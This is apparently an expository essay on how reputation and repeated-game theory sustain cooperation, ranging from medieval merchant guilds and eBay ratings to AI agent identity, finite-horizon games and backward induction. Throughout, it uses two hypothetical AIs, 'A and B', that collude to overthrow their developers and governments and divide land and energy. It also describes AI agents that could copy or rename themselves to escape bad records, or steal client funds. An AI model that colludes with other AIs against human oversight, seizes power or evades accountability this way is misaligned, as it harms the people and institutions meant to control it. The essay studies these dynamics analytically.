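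The model was meant to describe the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, but this history is also doubtful. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), argue that public authorities enforced contracts there. The model still explains how a record-keeper who could not use force could make a fine effective, even if the fairs did not depend on such a record-keeper.

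The other model deals with weak punishment. Foreign merchants needed protection from the rulers of the cities they visited, who could rob them or let others do so. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, ask what could restrain such a ruler. If he robs one merchant and only that merchant stays away, he loses the taxes on that merchant's trade. Once trade has grown to its most profitable size, this loss hardly matters to him, so he can rob a few merchants with little consequence. Only a boycott by many merchants would deter him.

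Such a boycott is hard to maintain. When most merchants stay away, goods become scarce and anyone who still comes can charge more. The ruler can also offer special privileges to those who return early. In the Maghribi model, an uninvolved merchant shuns the cheat because hiring someone else is cheaper, but here he gains by breaking the boycott. The three authors argue that merchant guilds solved this problem because they could punish their own members. When the Hanseatic League of German trading towns boycotted Flanders in 1358, it threatened to expel any town that disobeyed. Bruges offered Cologne, a member, trading privileges to break the boycott, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360. The Maghribis also once organised an embargo against Sicily.

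Multilateral punishment can therefore rest on self-interest or on coercion. People will readily avoid a cheat if dealing with him would be a bad bargain anyway. If they would profit from dealing with him, someone with power over them has to make them refuse.

### Old traders and their sons

In Greif's model, agents live forever, and the wages that keep them honest depend heavily on that assumption. An agent who knows this is his last year in trade has no later wages to lose. In the example above, only a wage of the full 100 dinars would keep him honest, and paying it would leave the merchant no better off than giving him the goods.

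A trader has less reason to cheat at the end of a single partnership than at the end of his career. Khalluf ben Musa once sold his partner's pepper at a low price and his own at a higher one, and shared the gain though he had no legal duty to. He was planning to wind down their dealings, so he had little to gain from his partner's goodwill. Greif concludes that he was protecting his name with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to smooth the end of a difficult partnership, and they note that his letter mentions hoping for a reward from God. The letter fits both motives, but Greif's explanation still shows how reputation could work in the last round of one relationship, provided the trader's career continues.

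The threat of losing future work could fail to restrain an agent who had lost interest in trade. Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother and his son to Fustat with goods to sell. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who fled and left a large debt. The authorities suspected the brother of helping him and confiscated the goods, and Abraham's son and another relative died after torture. The brother recovered the goods with a bribe, but Abraham had to ask the Jewish court for help in getting control of them. Greif remarks that the brother saw his future in alchemy rather than trade and was carrying a very large sum. Losing future work as an agent meant little to him, and family ties did not make up for that.

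Having sons could lengthen a trader's horizon more reliably. An online summary of Greif's 1993 article notes that traders passed both wealth and reputation on to the next generation, which makes the model's infinite horizon more believable. Goitein, the historian whose work on the Geniza both sides use, found that informal cooperation between traders could last for several generations. *Dynastic Repeated Games* states that if each player counts his successors' payoffs along with his own, a line of mortal players can have the same preferences as one player who lives forever.

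This works only as far as the father cares about his son's career and other traders hold the son to account for the father's conduct. In the example, a retiring agent whose son will take over on the usual terms leaves the son prospects worth about 88 dinars. If the father values these as highly as his own, and a theft would destroy them, the usual wage of 11.6 dinars still keeps him honest in his final year. If he values them half as much, he needs a wage of about 56 dinars to stay honest. Italian family firms solved part of the same problem through a lasting organisation that employed agents permanently. A Maghribi agent who had no heir in the trade, or whose heir would not suffer for his father's theft, could still profit by cheating on his last voyage.

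## Rating systems and the need for a lasting identity

A Maghribi merchant could ask traders he already wrote to whether an agent was honest. Someone buying old postcards from a stranger on an auction website usually knows nobody who has dealt with the seller. A rating system collects reports from past customers and shows them to every future customer. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) point out in *The value of reputation on eBay* that a website can add up these reports and send them to millions of people at almost no cost, whereas word of mouth loses much of the information and tells different buyers different things.

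On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other plus one, zero or minus one after each sale. A seller's score was the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones, and it appeared on each of the seller's listings. Buyers normally paid before the seller sent anything, so they were in the same position as the lender in the handshake loan. Four conditions have to hold for such a score to keep sellers honest:

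- The seller's identity must last, so that the record stays with whoever earned it.
- Customers must report what happened, and do so honestly.
- Future customers must read the reports and act on them, by paying less or going elsewhere.
- The seller must expect enough future business to make a good record worth more than the gain from cheating.

The second condition looks doubtful, because writing a report takes time and mostly helps other people, but about half of eBay's buyers left feedback. Only 1 per cent of sellers' ratings were negative, perhaps partly because buyers feared getting a negative rating in return. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative ratings when sellers deserved them, apparently because of this fear.

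### What an established name is worth

Studies that compare the prices of high-rated and low-rated sellers can mislead, because experienced sellers may also have better goods or write better descriptions. Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by having one seller use several names. One of them, John Swanson, was a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots, and a random device determined which lot in each pair he would sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new names. He listed the two lots in different weeks and gave every buyer the same service. The analysis excluded two pairs whose lots he had accidentally given different starting prices.

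Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots under his established name and 56 per cent under the new names. Allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimate that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 1 per cent less to 19 per cent more. Some of the premium may have come from old customers, since 23 of the 137 people who bid on the lots under his established name had left him feedback before the experiment.

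In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new names and gave each name one or two negative ratings. Over 35 further pairs, the names with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. Buyers were ignoring a useful warning, since earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings showed that 0.71 per cent of sales went badly when the seller had a clean record, compared with 2.5 per cent when the seller had one earlier neutral or negative rating. The researchers' best guess is that buyers looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the details. Another study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it beside the score in 2003.

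It is hard to say whether an 8 per cent premium is enough to keep a seller honest. A dealer who took the payment and kept the cards would gain their value, perhaps $15. If this forced him to start again under a new name, he would lose about as much in premiums over his next dozen sales. That loss would deter Swanson, who typically listed dozens of items a week, but not someone with one expensive item to sell.

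### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

A seller with a ruined record could register again and start from zero. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out and expelled her, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group expelled her too, she joined a third.

In their model, players in a large population meet at random each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. If names were permanent, players could sustain cooperation by defecting against whoever had misbehaved in the previous round. With free names this fails, because a player with A and B's payoffs could repeatedly defect for 5 points instead of 3, change its name and meet a trusting partner in the next round.

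The solution is to treat newcomers badly. Under a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues, a newcomer cooperates with an established player while the established player defects. With A and B's payoffs, a cheat who changes names would gain 2 points now but get 0 instead of 3 in the next round. If newcomers are rare, the convention deters cheating when d is at least two thirds.

Honest newcomers owe these dues too, because nobody can tell them from cheats with new names. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model lower the average payoff to about 5 per cent below what full cooperation would give. They prove that no other equilibrium gives a much higher average payoff in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. For example, if the whole population played grim trigger, newcomers would owe no dues, but a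 single typing error or vandal would end cooperation for everyone.

An entry fee can replace the dues, but it affects rich and poor differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a rich player cares about money a hundredth as much as a poor one, so a fee that lowers the rich player's payoff by 1 point lowers the poor player's by 100. Mutual cooperation earns a player 1 point a round, and the average player stays for only ten rounds, so a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep poor players out.

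Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one lasting name per site, using encryption so that even the intermediary does not know which name belongs to whom. People could still use disposable names, but others would distrust anyone who did. Friedman and Resnick's model does not cover sellers who cheat before they leave, because its players do not know when they will leave.

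### Who bears an AI's reputation?

The intermediary has to recognise a person who has already applied, which is much harder when the applicant is an AI. A language model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers set during training. A company can run many instances of the same weights at once, each with its own instructions, memory and customers, and can later retrain the model. An AI's reputation could therefore belong to the running instance, the weights, a series of versions sold under one name, or the developer.

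*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and brings in models from other companies. Months later, the FBI tells the householder that the connection has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the plan. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that a penalty deters an AI only if it falls on that AI and sets back its goals.

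The instance carries out the act, but it may not last long enough to have a reputation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that agents created for part of a task often stop existing when it ends, and that an agent can create others without registering them. The weights last longer, and copies of them tend to behave alike, so one customer's experience is useful to the next. But behaviour also depends on the software around the model and on its operator. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for rating contributors to open-source software, would distinguish the model family, the deployed version, the surrounding software and the operator, because with a single score a trustworthy operator could be blamed for someone else's risky tool.

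*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) instead treats the stored identity, memory and code as the lasting agent, and the model as replaceable. This suits a personal assistant whose user wants it to remember unfinished work. It works less well for ratings, because they are useful only if past conduct predicts future conduct, and a new model could behave differently under the old name. Evidence that the behaviour has stayed the same would help, but it would not show who is responsible. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether agents keep to their declared values and commitments when the model changes, but explicitly does not address whether two runs belong to the same responsible party.

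Like a trader with a son, an AI would protect the reputation of a later version only if it valued that version's prospects. The developer is the most lasting identity to which a reputation could attach, and it has customers to lose, so concern for its reputation can lead it to restrain an AI that it controls. This would not restrain AI A and AI B, because they are overthrowing their developers along with everyone else.

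Suppose an AI agent translates contracts for a fee and has 400 good ratings. Its operator can make fifty copies of it, rename it after a serious mistake, or retrain its model. Each of these can undermine all four conditions.

| Condition | Copying | Renaming | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Fifty agents share one record, or each starts without one | The bad record stays with an abandoned name | The name stays, but the behaviour may change |
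| Honest reports | Copies can pose as customers and praise one another | False reviewers can return under new names | Old reports may be accurate but out of date |
| Readers who act | Customers may not know which copy did the earlier work | Customers distrust all new agents, including honest ones | Customers must guess how much old ratings still count |
| Future business | A copy about to be shut down has no later work of its own to lose, though copies that share one goal may care about each other's | A new name can win the business back | The new version may not want what the old one was working for |

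Copying can also make a lost reputation easier to rebuild. In the model from *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025), an agent can be in many places and so work many jobs at once, which brings it more reviews. An agent could then quickly build a respectable record under a new name, which would shorten the period of distrust that is supposed to deter cheats.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's choice between protecting its reputation and stealing from its clients. A better reputation brings more future income, but it also leads clients to entrust the agent with more money, so there is more to steal. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of clients' money a month, earns $100 for doing so, and values income a month away at 95% of income now. Stealing the money would bring in $900 more than working honestly that month. If theft ended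 the agent's career, it would lose future fees worth $1,900, so it would stay honest. If it could regain the same business under a new name after six months without work, it would lose only about $503, so it would gain by stealing.

A deposit of $400 that the agent forfeited if it stole would be just enough to reverse that result. Gatta and colleagues consider such deposits, but note that larger ones also make honest work more expensive. As a practical example of the problem, they describe ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for registries of AI agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, where anyone can create a new identity without permission.

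Arbel and colleagues would instead give AIs a lasting legal identity through companies that humans own and AIs run. Each company would hold money and computing power, act through a unique digital certificate and pay damages from its own assets. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving companies would behave like agents with stable aims. This prediction is theoretical. The scheme also relies on courts that can seize a company's assets, so it could not help AI A and AI B once they had removed those courts.

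### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reputation among language-model agents whose identities were not in doubt. Nine agents played a giving game for 36 rounds. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that another received 5. No pair met twice, so the recipient could never return the favour. In some runs, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, choosing a tone from praise to harsh criticism.

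If the game has no end and recipients report truthfully, generosity can be an equilibrium. A donor who refuses saves 1 point but loses 5 in the next round, when it is due to receive, so giving is worthwhile if d is at least 0.2, and the researchers set it at 0.99. If the game has a known last round, theory predicts that nobody gives at any point, even with gossip.

The study tested eight models and classed four as chat models and four as reasoning models. The table lists the percentage of rounds in which donors gave, averaged over five runs.

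| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (reasoning) | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (reasoning) | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini (chat) | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick (chat) | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8 | 60 | 0 |

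Gossip greatly increased giving in the supposedly endless game. The effect varied more between models in a second game, a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, where cooperation with gossip ranged from 17 per cent for LLaMA 4 Maverick to 100 per cent for DeepSeek's reasoning model.

Some of the gossip was false. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3 once condemned a generous donor as a defector. Cooperation usually survived such errors. When Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders did with most models. But the proof that honest gossip can be an equilibrium assumes that recipients gain nothing by lying, which is often untrue among competitors.

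The experiment also guaranteed the first condition for a working rating system, since every agent kept one name, the message log was permanent, and no agent could return as a newcomer. The instructions told the agents to be rational, far-sighted and self-interested, and to ask whether deviating would raise their total payoff. The results therefore show that several models from 2024 and 2025 could follow these incentives when asked to. They are weaker evidence of how AI agents would treat one another without such instructions.

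All the games stopped after 36 rounds, including the "endless" ones. The agents behaved differently because the instructions described the ending differently. DeepSeek's reasoning model always gave when told that the game would continue indefinitely and never gave when told that round 36 would be the last.

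## Why a known last round can undo all the earlier ones

Backward induction means solving a game from its last round back to its first. It leads to the prediction that nobody gives in the giving game when the last round is known.

Suppose A and B play the game in the payoff table exactly ten times, both know this, and neither discounts later points. No round follows round 10, so it is a one-shot game and both defect. Each gets 1 point, whatever has happened before. In round 9, each can therefore count on 1 further point whatever it does. That point raises the payoffs from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 4, 2 and 1, and defection is still the better choice against either move. Both defect in round 9, so in round 8 each can count on 2 further points whatever it does. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect throughout. They finish with 10 points each, when they would have had 30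 if they had always cooperated.

B could threaten to defect in round 10 if A defects in round 9, but B will defect in round 10 anyway. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, point out that allowing threats that aren't credible would make no difference. If A and B ever cooperated in equilibrium, there would be a last round in which one of them might cooperate. That player would gain by defecting in that round, because there would be no later cooperation to lose.

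The argument has four premises:

- Both players know which round is the last.
- The one-round game has a single equilibrium, so earlier conduct cannot change what happens in the last round.
- Both players are rational, meaning that each always chooses whatever will bring it the most points from then on.
- All of this is common knowledge: both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

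The longer the game, the more the argument relies on the last premise. In round 10, A defects whatever it thinks of B. To be sure of defecting in round 9, A must also expect B to be rational in round 10. In round 8, A must expect B to be rational and to expect the same of A. Each earlier round adds another layer of expectation, so a hundred-round game needs about a hundred layers.

### A chain store and a centipede

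The German economist Reinhard Selten found a case in which seemingly sound reasoning leads step by step to a conclusion that seems wrong. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide in turn, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival stays out, it gets 1 point and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, for 2 points each, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

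In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it will share the market and the rival enters. A price war in the nineteenth town could not keep the last rival out, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40 points. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) takes its title from the clash between this result and how a sensible chain would plausibly behave. Selten thought that explaining this behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

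Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, shows what the chain might gain by fighting. If it starts price wars against the first seven rivals and the next nine stay out, those nine towns alone bring it 45 points. But if everyone knows that the chain is rational and what its payoffs are, as Selten assumed, the rivals can learn nothing about it from a price war. Reputation could work if the rivals thought there was even a small chance that the chain profited from price wars.

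*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) describes a game that economists now call the centipede. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. Each time a player passes, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 3. The game lasts at most ten moves, and if both players always pass, each finishes with 10 points.

The player at the tenth move gets 11 points by stopping and 10 by passing, so that player stops. The other player foresees this at the ninth move and stops there, getting 8 points instead of 7. Backward induction applies the same reasoning to each earlier move, back to the first, where the first player stops and both get nothing.

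### When nobody is sure which round is the last

Without a known last round, backward induction cannot start. A fixed chance of another round works like the discount factor, so with A and B's payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least a half. At exactly a half, the game lasts only two rounds on average. But if A and B know that they will play exactly a thousand rounds, they cannot sustain cooperation in any of them.

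Cooperation can fail even when no round is certain to be the last. Suppose the chance of another round shrinks over time and eventually stays below one in five. From then on, the expected number of further rounds is always less than a quarter. Punishment can take at most 4 points a round from a player, so less than 1 point in total on average, while cooperating always gives up at least 1 point now. Neither player will cooperate from then on, and backward induction rules out cooperation in all the earlier rounds too. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show that the same happens in any game with finitely many moves and a single equilibrium if the chance of continuing falls towards zero. They conclude that an endless game is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

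Players can also be unsure which round is last when they have narrowed the length to two possibilities. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes a game in which one player hears the true number of rounds and the other hears a number five lower. Neither knows which of them heard the true number. Suppose the game has 15 rounds, and A hears 10 while B hears 15. Once round 11 begins, A knows that there are 15 rounds, but even in round 15, B thinks there might be 20.

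If round 15 is the last, A will defect in it, so B loses 1 point by cooperating. If there are five more rounds, B gains 10 points by keeping cooperation going. B therefore cooperates if it thinks the chance of more rounds is at least one in eleven. A can foresee this, so it cooperates in round 14 to get 5 points instead of 1 in round 15. Both players cooperate through the second-last round, even though each always knew the game would end within a few rounds of the number it heard.

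The mathematician Abraham Neyman proved that much smaller doubts about the game's length can be enough. In Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), the players always know the length to within a fixed number of rounds. They almost always know it exactly, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, but not infinitely many. This remaining doubt lets them come close to any outcome that the folk theorem permits. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players are never wrong by more than one round.

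Milchtaich and Weiss note that Neyman's method requires some chance, however tiny, that the game will outlast any given number of rounds. In the game with two numbers, if everyone knew that play could not exceed 100 rounds, a player who heard 100 would know that round 100 was the last, and the unravelling would start there. So if it were common knowledge that the two AIs' dealings would end within a century, uncertainty about the exact year would not save their agreement.

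### When the last round can go well or badly

A known last round need not undo the earlier ones if that round has more than one equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, players in a long enough finite game can come close to any average payoffs that the folk theorem permits. With two players, it is enough that the one-round game has two equilibria that give each player different payoffs.

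Suppose A and B have a third option, which is to lay waste to the territory that they are dividing.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B lays waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A lays waste | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Mutual devastation is now one too, because if one AI chooses devastation, the other gets minus 2 by also choosing it and minus 3 by doing anything else.

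This allows A and B to cooperate in a game of only two rounds. They agree to cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2, but to lay waste in round 2 if either defected in round 1. A gets 3 + 1 = 4 points by keeping the agreement and 5 − 2 = 3 points by breaking it. The threat is credible because neither AI would gain by sparing the territory while the other destroyed it. In a ten-round game, the same threat can support nine rounds of cooperation.

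The two AIs might still agree to skip the punishment, since both would prefer ordinary defection to devastation. The threat also works only if the victim of the first attack can strike back in the next round.

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, worked out exactly when finite games allow such threats. At least one player must have two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game. The others can then influence that player near the end by promising the better equilibrium or threatening the worse one. If that player's conduct changes what a second player can get, the second player can be influenced too, and so on. In Smith's three-player example, one player's payoff can vary in a game of any length, another's only in games of at least 5 rounds, and the third's only in games of at least 19.

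If this chain never reaches a player, that player gets only their one-round equilibrium payoff, however long the game is. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the chain can't start because each player has only one equilibrium payoff.

Trockel's own answer to the chain-store paradox also relies on a second equilibrium. He has the chain choose between sharing and fighting without seeing whether the rival has entered. If the chain expects the rival to stay out, planning to fight doesn't reduce its profit, so the rival can fear a price war and still believe the chain is rational. Trockel considers this a fair model of Selten's story, because the choice only matters if the rival enters. But if the chain can change its mind when the new shop opens, the game is the same as Selten's original.

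In their 1998 synthesis, Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a finite game followed by an end-game. Cooperation in the earlier part depends much more on whether players can lose enough in the end-game than on the length of the whole game. For A and B, this means asking what each could still lose after the other had made its last important move.

### Players who overlook gains, make mistakes or change

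Perfectly rational players take every available gain, however small. Benoît and Krishna describe a more relaxed standard, which Roy Radner proposed in 1980, under which players are satisfied if their average payoff is close to the best they could get. If A and B both play grim trigger for ten rounds, A's best deviation is to defect in round 10, which earns it 32 points instead of 30, a gain of 0.2 points a round. In a game of a thousand rounds, the gain is only 0.002 points a round, so a player who ignored gains of less than 0.01 points a round would keep cooperating to the end.

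Averaging makes the temptation look smaller than it is, since A still gains 2 points in total. An alternative is to assume that players ignore any total gain below some fixed amount. But while 2 points are trivial beside a total of 3,000, they are a large share of what A can still earn in the last round, so a player who reconsiders its choice then has little reason to ignore them. If the last round also had much higher stakes than the others, even the average gain might be large.

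When players can cooperate by degrees, much smaller lapses from self-interest can sustain cooperation. Benoît and Krishna report a theorem of Chou and Geanakoplos that, in a long game, it can be enough for players to ignore total gains up to some positive amount, however small. Players can then cooperate slightly in the last round and withhold that cooperation from anyone who cheated earlier. This threat supports slightly more cooperation in the round before, and so on backwards.

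Neyman argued in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1985) that limited memory can also help sustain cooperation. In his model, each player is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. A machine needs only two states to play grim trigger, one for cooperating and one for punishing. To cooperate nine times and then defect in round 10, it needs ten states, because it has to count the rounds. If both machines have fewer than ten states and one plays grim trigger, the other can't do better than to play it too. This may apply to simple software or to people who lose track, but an AI capable of helping to overthrow governments could surely keep track of the rounds.

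Rosenthal suggests that sensible players treat each other's future moves as uncertain. In the centipede, he supposes that a player picks the better of two options with a probability that starts at a half and rises with the difference between them. At the tenth move, stopping is better by 1 point, and the player stops with probability 0.9. The one-in-ten chance of a pass raises the value of passing at the ninth move from 7 to 7.3 points. Stopping there is still worth 8, but the smaller difference lowers the probability of stopping to 0.78. Working backward, passing is already slightly better than stopping at the seventh move, and it becomes certain before the calculation reaches the first move.

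Small doubts about the end of the game can therefore lead players to cooperate confidently at the beginning. Rosenthal thinks the same process would keep most of the chain store's rivals out. He admits his formula is hard to take literally, but the doubts would compound similarly under many other formulas, as long as players make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them.

Backward induction through the prisoner's dilemma also assumes that the payoffs stay the same. Milchtaich and Weiss consider players who come to care about each other as they cooperate. Suppose A at first cares only about its own points, and each round of cooperation shifts a fifth of its remaining selfish concern to the average of both players' points. By round 10, A values defecting at about 2.8 points and cooperating at 3, so it no longer wants to defect. In their model with a fixed number of rounds, if cooperation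 is worthwhile in the first and last rounds, it is also worthwhile in the middle. Colleagues or neighbours could come to care about each other in this way, but an AI's goals would not necessarily change like this.

### What to believe after an impossible move

The remaining premise, common knowledge of rationality, has caused the longest dispute. Suppose A cooperates in round 1. By backward induction, B should defect in round 2, because B knows that A is rational and will defect from then on. But B also expected a rational A to defect in round 1, so something B believed must be false. A may have made a mistake, may not be rational, or may doubt that B is rational. If B decides that A is likely to go on cooperating for a while, B may do better to cooperate too. A can foresee this, so it is no longer obvious that A should defect in round 1.

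Rosenthal had already raised the problem with a game in which the second player gets a move only if the first has done something that no equilibrium allows. He thought it hopeless to advise the second player without knowing more about the situation. Pettit and Sugden (1989) object in *The Backward Induction Paradox* that players are not entitled to assume they will still believe in each other's rationality in later rounds. Binmore writes in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that he questioned the principle in 1987. He believes game theorists now generally accept that rational players might abandon backward induction once someone has departed from it.

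Robert Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game where players move in turn and see every earlier move, they will reach the outcome that backward induction predicts. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that in the centipede the same outcome follows if the players have common knowledge at the start only that they will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. A rational player passes only if it thinks the other may pass next. The other would pass only if it thought the same about the following move, and so on up to the tenth move, where passing is irrational. Common knowledge rules out that last pass, so the first player stops at once.

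Aumann's result concerns what happens if the premise is true, in which case nobody makes the surprising move. His critics reply that the first player's reason for stopping depends on what the second would do after a pass, and therefore on what the second would then believe. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), by one of those critics, concedes that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted, so part of the dispute is over what it means to know that someone is rational. Backward induction works if B would keep expecting A to be rational after any number of surprises. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) tries to base the argument on a weaker assumption, that the players do not positively believe they will be irrational later. Even that assumption seems hard for B to maintain after A has cooperated eight times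 in a row.

The critics' argument is most convincing early in a long game, when a surprising move can still lead to many rounds of cooperation. It doesn't apply to round 10, where A gains by defecting whatever it believes about B. If most of what the two AIs want is at stake in that round, both are still at risk even if the critics are right about the earlier rounds.

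## How uncertainty about the other player restores cooperation

Backward induction assumes that A and B are certain of each other's rationality. Suppose instead that A sees a 5 per cent chance that B's designers locked it into tit-for-tat, so it copies A's last move even when another move would earn it more points. A rational B now has a reason to behave as if it were locked in, because A may then keep cooperating. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a doubt of this kind is enough to produce cooperation through most of a long game, even though both players know which round is the last.

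In their model, B is one of two types. With a small probability q it can only play tit-for-tat, and otherwise it is rational and has the usual payoffs. Only B knows which type it is. The players add up their points without discounting.

### Why a rational player imitates

The proof starts with the case where B defects just after A has cooperated. Tit-for-tat never does this, so A then knows that B is rational, B knows that A knows, and so on. Backward induction therefore applies to the rest of the game, and both players defect until the end.

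If A defects, B will defect in the next round whatever its type. A tit-for-tat B copies A's last move, and a rational B that cooperated would lose points and reveal that it isn't playing tit-for-tat.

A can protect itself by cooperating until B defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. If B is the tit-for-tat type, A gets 3 points in every remaining round instead of the 1 from mutual defection. If B is rational, A loses at most 1 point, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in the round when B first defects. With 200 rounds left and q at 0.05, A can therefore expect at least 19 more points than from mutual defection. If A has just defected, it must first cooperate once while B retaliates, losing one more point and one round of mutual cooperation.

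A rational B can share in this gain. If B imitates tit-for-tat by copying A's moves, its total can never fall more than 5 points behind A's, because B retaliates after any round in which A exploits it. This also leaves A at least as well off as B's equilibrium strategy would, so B can guarantee itself A's guaranteed gain minus 5 points.

If B defects while A cooperates, B gets 5 points at once and 1 point a round afterwards, which is 4 points more than mutual defection throughout. With 200 rounds left, imitation is worth at least 11.8 points more than mutual defection, even if B assumes the worst at every step, so B is certain to imitate. As the end approaches, the guaranteed gain from imitation shrinks, while the gain from defecting stays at 4 points.

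The argument applies to every sequential equilibrium, in which players always make the best move for the rest of the game given their beliefs, and revise those beliefs consistently with what they have seen. So constant defection, which is always an equilibrium of the endless game, is not an equilibrium of this game if it is long enough.

### How long the imitation lasts

Kreps and colleagues use a scale on which mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. To convert A and B's payoffs, subtract 1 and divide by 2. A lone defector then gets a = 2 and a lone cooperator gets b = −0.5. The rational player imitates for certain while the number of rounds left is greater than

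(2a − 4b + 2q)/q

When q is 0.05, this is (4 + 2 + 0.1)/0.05, or 122 rounds. When q is 0.1, it is 62. So in a game of a thousand rounds, if A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is the tit-for-tat type, a rational B will play tit-for-tat for at least the first 878 rounds.

A might still defect now and then, although A loses from B's retaliation. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game. At q = 0.05 the limit is a little over 600 rounds. If the players avoid any equilibrium when another is better for one of them and no worse for the other, nobody defects while more than 123 rounds remain.

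Kreps and colleagues call these guaranteed bounds loose, and the real stretch of defection may be much shorter. With a = 1.5 and b = −1, the bound would allow for defection in the last ten rounds even if A were certain that B was the tit-for-tat type, though A should then defect only in the last one. Kreps and colleagues don't work out the endgame, when little future remains to lose, because equilibrium play there is very complicated. Andreoni and Miller report in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the model appeared to predict behaviour well in the laboratory.

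The number of rounds left is what matters, and that depends on how often the players meet. 122 rounds take four months if A and B make one decision a day, but longer than a human lifetime if they make one a year. Two AIs that divided their joint project into thousands of small steps could therefore limit the risky period to a short time at the end. But every round has the same stakes in this calculation, so it wouldn't apply if the last step decided who got most of the land and energy.

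### A pretence that fools nobody

A and B can cooperate even when A knows that B is rational, provided B isn't sure that A knows. B then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling A, and A pretends to be fooled because it also earns more that way. The pretence can continue even if B knows that A knows, as long as A is unsure whether B knows this. Only common knowledge that B is not the tit-for-tat type rules out this cooperation.

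Whether doubt restores cooperation depends more on the kind of doubt than on its size. Kreps and colleagues also consider a B that may enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting A. If A has this doubt about B, but everyone knows that A prefers to defect, both players defect throughout. A will defect in the last round, and even a B that enjoys mutual cooperation gets nothing from cooperating alone, so both defect in that round and backward induction proceeds as before. If each player has this doubt about the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to do so, because constant defection is also an equilibrium.

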